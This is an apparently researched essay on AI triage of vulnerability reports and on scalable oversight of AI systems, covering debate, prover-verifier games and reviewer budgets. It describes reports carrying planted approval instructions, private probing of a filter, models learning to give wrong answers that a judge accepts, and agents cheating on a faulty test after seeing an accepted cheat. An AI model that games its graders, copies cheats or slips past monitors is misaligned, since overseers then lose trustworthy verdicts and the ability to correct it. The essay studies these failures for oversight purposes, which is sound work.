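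A low severity rating implies that the flaw can't lead to anything much worse, which a report rarely establishes. Reporters also tend to describe what a flaw could lead to, partly because more severe flaws earn larger rewards. One report showed that users of a website could change their email address without entering a password. A recent model rated this flaw 6.1 out of 10, based on a scenario in which an attacker used it to take over accounts, which the reporter had never claimed. After the researchers rewrote the report to separate the claims from the observed behaviour, the same model rated the flaw 4.2.

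The rewriting test covered only four reports, and for three of them the correct rating was uncertain because the two published ratings disagreed. Most of the models were also old, but Anthropic's newer models have likewise rated flaws higher than maintainers did, so the problem has persisted through at least some model improvements.

### Reports written for the checker

Once senders know that a machine reads their reports first, they can tailor the reports to it, for example by including instructions to approve them. Nitu's tool treats everything in a report, including attachments and linked pages, as evidence to test and never as instructions. That stops the crudest attacks if the model reliably distinguishes evidence from instructions.

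Senders can also reword a rejected report and submit it again. If each version of a false report has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, but a sender with a copy of the same model can test hundreds of versions privately and submit only one that passes. The vendor's filter would then remove almost nothing, because every report would already have passed it.

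Honest senders may do the same thing to spare the vendor bad reports, which is useful. But once senders have access to the filter, the vendor can no longer rely on the error rates it measured before then. Rewording a report does little to help it pass a test that reruns the proof of concept.

### How many rejections must people read?

The only direct way to find out how many real flaws a filter dismisses is to have people read some of the reports it rejected. In the example, the filter rejected about 857 reports, including two or three real ones. If reviewers read 100 of the rejected reports at random and find no real flaws, they can be 95% confident only that the filter dismissed no more than about 23. About 47 real reports passed, so the filter could still be missing a third of all real flaws.

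Reviewers would need to read a sample of about 340 dismissed reports, and find no real flaws in it, to show with the same confidence that the filter dismissed no more than five. At an hour per report, this would take 40% of the time the filter saved. A sample that large would also probably contain one of the two or three flaws the filter dismissed, and the reviewers would then have to read even more reports.

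Auditing a large queue takes proportionally less work than auditing a small one. To show that fewer than 0.6% of rejections are mistakes, reviewers need to find no mistakes in a sample of about 500, whether the filter has rejected 10,000 reports or a million. The result holds only while the filter and the incoming reports stay much the same, so a new model or a new style of report requires a new audit.

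Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber genuine misses when those are so rare. If reviewers wrongly accept 1% of false reports, a sample of 340 will produce three or four reports wrongly counted as misses, along with about one genuine miss. The two people who labelled alarms for Xiong and Zhang's second sample initially disagreed on seven out of 50.

Vendors can test the filter with less work by slipping old, confirmed reports into the queue. If 95 out of 100 pass, the filter probably passes between 89% and 98% of reports like these. But the model may have been trained on the old reports, and new flaws may not resemble the old ones. Vendors can also count how often they have to reopen a case, as Nitu does at Splunk, though this count misses any mistakes that nobody notices.

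An overall agreement rate can't replace these tests. In *Agents vs. agents*, the software company Elastic reports that its AI triage agent costs about two dollars a report and matches human decisions 85% of the time. Elastic calibrated it on 3,300 real reports, a much larger test than most. But in a queue where 85% of reports are invalid, a program that rejected everything would also agree with people 85% of the time. The useful figure is the share of real flaws among the reports the agent would dismiss.

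### The work left for people

The first pass has clearly become cheaper and faster. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and at $2 each, its agent could have assessed them all for under $3,000. At Splunk, triaging one report by hand takes two or three hours. Nitu's tool reached a proposed verdict up to 20 times faster, or in six to nine minutes at best, but a person still needs time to review the evidence.

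Companies differ in how much of the decision they automate. Bugcrowd says that a person reviews every submission its AI handles, which makes it less likely that real flaws are dismissed but limits how much work the AI saves. Nitu's tool automatically posts its verdict to an internal ticket, but only with supporting evidence. It can't mark a report as false just because it failed to reproduce the problem, and it leaves the case open if the evidence is missing or conflicting. People can still change the verdict, and they decide on bounties, handle exceptions and talk to the researchers.

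Most of the remaining work is reviewing real reports, which a better filter can't remove. In the example, this takes 380 of the reviewers' 475 hours. A perfect filter would pass all 50 real reports and nothing else, and reviewing those would still take 400 hours. AI can shorten the reviews by supplying a proof of concept or tracing the cause. But someone who knows the product still has to decide whether the behaviour violates a guarantee made to users, as curl's maintainers did for Anthropic's findings.

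## What does this evidence imply for overseeing AI systems that do technical work?

If a language model writes an entire code base, no overseer can reliably find every subtle bug in it. But if a second model names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, the overseer only has to check that one claim. Leike (2023) used this example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* to argue that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He thinks the same is true of academic research, including alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. If he is right, people could hand much of that research to AI and judge the results.

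### Leike's argument and the objection to it

Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-one work by themselves. For level-two work they need an AI assistant, but the assistant's job, such as pointing out a bug, is level-one work, so people can check it. Level-three work needs a level-two assistant, and so on. Leike expects even level two to get people very far. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he describes the goal as a system that helps develop better alignment techniques, which is less ambitious than solving the whole problem at once.

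A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Wentworth had the same worry about Christiano's plans for delegation. Leike raised the problem in his talk and gave a partial answer. He argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people with good ideas couldn't convince anyone else, and everyone would have to think of the same ideas independently. That seemed strange to him, so he remained hopeful.

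His answer shows that readers can often recognise a sound idea, but they also have to resist unsound ones. Human researchers make this easier because they usually want to be right and don't try to hide their mistakes. A model that learns from reviewers' approval may come to make its mistakes mainly where reviewers don't look.

Bug triage supports Leike's example. Mu's analysts eventually reproduced nearly 96% of the flaws they were given, and curl's maintainers confirmed a complicated, severe flaw within hours because the report included a complete demonstration. But reviewers need specific help. When Braz and colleagues told reviewers only that the code contained a vulnerability, 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number then found it.

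Leike's plan also requires the overseer to draw a conclusion when the assistant finds nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious flaw, and the assistant exposes 80 of them without raising any false alarms. Of the remaining 920 changes, 20 are flawed, or about 2%. Now suppose the model that writes the code learns to avoid the mistakes the assistant catches, but makes enough mistakes of other kinds that it still produces 100 flawed changes, of which the assistant exposes only 20. Of the remaining 980 changes, 80 are flawed, or about 8%. Every flaw the assistant reports is still real, but a change it passes is now only slightly less likely to be flawed than an unchecked one, at 8% compared with 10%.

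The agents in *PatchBench* often wrote patches that stopped the original crash without removing its cause, which shows a similar gap between the visible test and the real goal. Shen and colleagues didn't examine how the agents were trained, so this doesn't prove that training on a weak test caused the gap.

### What evidence can each kind of work carry?

Leike and his critics can both be right about different kinds of work, because a reviewer is hardest to fool when there is something to check besides the write-up. For a claim that something can happen, the best protection is a runnable demonstration, because the reviewer can see whether the program crashes however persuasive the report is. A formal proof gives the same protection for a claim about every input, provided that someone reads the statement being proved. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought to test. Without any of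 these, the reviewer has to rely on expert judgement alone.

| Work | Evidence a computer can check | What an expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | A proof of concept | Whether the behaviour breaks a security promise, how severe it is and whether it is new |
| Patch | Tests, and sometimes a formal proof of one property | Whether it removes the cause and preserves what users need |
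| Research code | Tests and a repeat of the reported result | Whether the experiment measures what it is meant to measure |
| Alignment proposal | Experiments on parts of it | Whether the argument holds for systems nobody has built yet |

Vulnerability reports are easier to verify than patches because a single run can settle a report's central claim, while a patch's central claim covers every input the program might receive. A formal proof that the program never crashes would establish part of that claim, but it wouldn't show that the program still does its job.

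Rerunning research code doesn't always show whether its result is valid. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method raises a model's test score from 60% to 75%. If some of the test questions slipped into the training data, the result is wrong, but a checker who reruns the code will still get 75%. To catch the error, someone has to think of that problem and look for it.

Alignment proposals come last, though they vary widely. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that once AI has successfully automated other sciences, people should be reasonably optimistic about automating the alignment research that resembles them, because companies will by then have had commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate such work. He is more worried about "conceptual" research, which resembles philosophy or forecasting, because he thinks people have a worse record of evaluating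 it. He defines this category by how people can evaluate the research, regardless of the skills needed to produce it.

Even a conceptual proposal can sometimes be refuted by a single counterexample. For example, one attempt at sabotage that gets past a monitor disproves the claim that the monitor will catch every attempt. An overseer can therefore ask other AI systems to attack a proposal and can check any successful attack with little effort. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for the proposal than a successful one is against it, because the attackers may lack skill or, if they have aims of their own, may not be trying.

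### A fixed number of expert hours

Suppose a company has 200 hours of expert time a week to review its AI system's work, and each item takes four hours to judge from scratch. The experts can review 50 items a week. If each item instead comes with evidence that cuts the review to half an hour, they can review 400.

In practice, only some work can come with such evidence. In the last column below, half of the items have it, and the experts review those first.

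| Items per week | Share reviewed if none carry evidence | Share reviewed if all carry evidence | If half do, share of the other half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 88% |
| 200 | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| 400 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 800 | 6% | 50% | 0% |

Evidence makes the experts eight times as productive, but three doublings of output cancel that gain. At 800 items a week, the experts review the half that comes with evidence and none of the half that depends on their judgement alone, which would include the alignment proposals. Completed reviews would reach a record 400 a week, so a manager who counted only those would not notice the unreviewed half.

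The company could reserve half of the hours for the harder items, which makes sense if a mistake in them would do more damage. The experts would then review half of the items with evidence but still only 25 of the 400 harder ones, or 6%.

Random sampling is a good use of a small budget for estimating the average quality of work, but it is poor protection against rare disasters. If eight of 800 items are dangerous and experts review 50 at random, they have only a 40% chance of seeing any of the eight. Training can also work from a sample, because what a model learns from a few verdicts affects all its later work. For the same reason, mistakes in those verdicts are especially harmful.

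### Hypotheses waiting for the laboratory

Scientists who use AI already report something like this shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on how people use Google's AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

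Checking uses up part of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, and its online panels may have included too many frequent AI users. Still, most of these scientists saved considerable time even after checking, a better result than curl's maintainers had. Unlike the maintainers, who have to read what strangers send, the scientists choose what to ask and benefit from the answers themselves.

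Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how much more work it can take to test a hypothesis than to propose one. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's AI system Co-Scientist took two days to return five possible explanations, with the team's unpublished answer at the top. Penadés could tell that this answer was right only because his team had already done the work. Another laboratory would still have had to run experiments to test the five explanations.

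Mathematics doesn't depend on slow laboratory work, but Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" in the field, as AI produces results faster than people can absorb them. Scientists also don't question everything AI gives them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without mentioning it in the chat.

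### Learning what the checker accepts

If a model discovers a weakness in its grader during training, all copies of the model can share the resulting habit.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a smaller model judging its answers. They knew the right answers but used them only to monitor the training. The model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell because it was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A developer without the right answers would have seen only the rising rewards and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

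Cheating can also spread between AI agents without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by making its code return the wrong answer for that input, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

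Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating, because even a rejected cheat shows them a method that works. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats submitted, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked best when they came early. If the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent brought cheating down to 20%. After an acceptance, 82% still cheated despite the same warning. Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

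A triager who accepts one bad report wastes some money and time, but these results show that when an automatic check accepts one cheat, a whole team of agents can start cheating. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

The rates may not carry over to other work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating was also less common when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 39% for the fresh agents and 32% for agents that had not seen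 one.

### What an overseer can demand from an AI system

An AI system can supply extra evidence for only the cost of computing, and it will keep answering follow-up questions when a person might lose patience. The overseer can also ask several copies the same question separately and compare their answers. This may expose invented details, but not a mistake that all the copies make.

But someone has to read the answers. If each takes three minutes, twenty take an hour, so an overseer gains most from requests whose results a program can check. Asking questions also may not be enough to uncover the truth if the system is trying to persuade.

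*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an adviser, argued for one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The statement it argued for was sometimes true and sometimes false. Human judges could question the adviser before making a final choice. They chose correctly 51% of the time before hearing the adviser and 49% afterwards, so the exchange didn't help.

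### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument can rely on the opponent to point it out, much as a triager relies on a proof of concept.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge might have to read. Suppose Alice claims to have done a computation made of simple logical steps. She writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then the result Alice gave for it and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most

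log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

A bit is a single yes-or-no value. A computation with a million steps needs about 23 bits, and one with a billion needs 33. Bob can win by finding a mistake Alice made, but he has no error to point to if she made none.

The result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited ability and that the judge never misreads a step. It also counts how much the judge reads, which can be a poor guide to how long judging takes. MITRE and curl took months to settle one disputed point about a threat model, far longer than the moment it takes to check one logical step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to that situation because it treats human judgements as a limited resource and looks for debates that need few of them, but those judgements can still be wrong.

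Debate has helped human judges somewhat. When Carro and colleagues replaced the single adviser with two debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. In one group format that gave some votes more weight than others, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

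Results with AI judges are mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models began with much more information about the topics than the people had, so the debates could add less.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, but did not raise it for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

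In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge did less checking itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a similar failure occurs in triage, where a busy reader may skip the test because a report sounds confident.

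Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so an overseer can save the judge most of the reading by leaving out these replies. This would be worth trying with human experts, whose time costs far more than a model's.

Training produced more encouraging results than a single debate. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak.

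| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but it also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out objections that need more space. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate therefore adds a second model that learns what the judge accepts, and a developer has to keep the two models evenly matched.

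### Training work to be checkable

A developer can also reward a model for making its work easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can judge correctly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. If a review takes two hours instead of four, the same experts can check twice as much work.

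A model may become less accurate when its solutions have to be both correct and easy to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides these jobs between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to verify, without changing its answer. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but researchers have not yet tested how much easier they are for people to follow.

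Rewriting can make a proof or a program clearer, but it can't supply a missing specification. A clearer alignment proposal would be quicker to read, but the reader would still have to decide whether its assumptions hold. If the rewriter learns from the reader's approval, it may also learn to make weak arguments read smoothly.

In his talk, Leike also described a way to test whether any of these methods helps, which he credited to another researcher at the workshop. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They then show each evaluator one of the two versions at random, with or without the assistant, and check who finds the flaw. In a broadly similar experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by an AI model. Members of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might detect a planted flaw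 by its unnatural style, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is.

The same test could measure judge effort if the researchers recorded the evaluators' time. Suppose evaluators find 40% of planted flaws in an hour on their own and 70% in half an hour with an assistant. They would be finding flaws three and a half times as fast with the assistant. If the assistant helped with planted bugs in code but not with planted errors in alignment arguments, the overseer would know to spend the saved time on the arguments.
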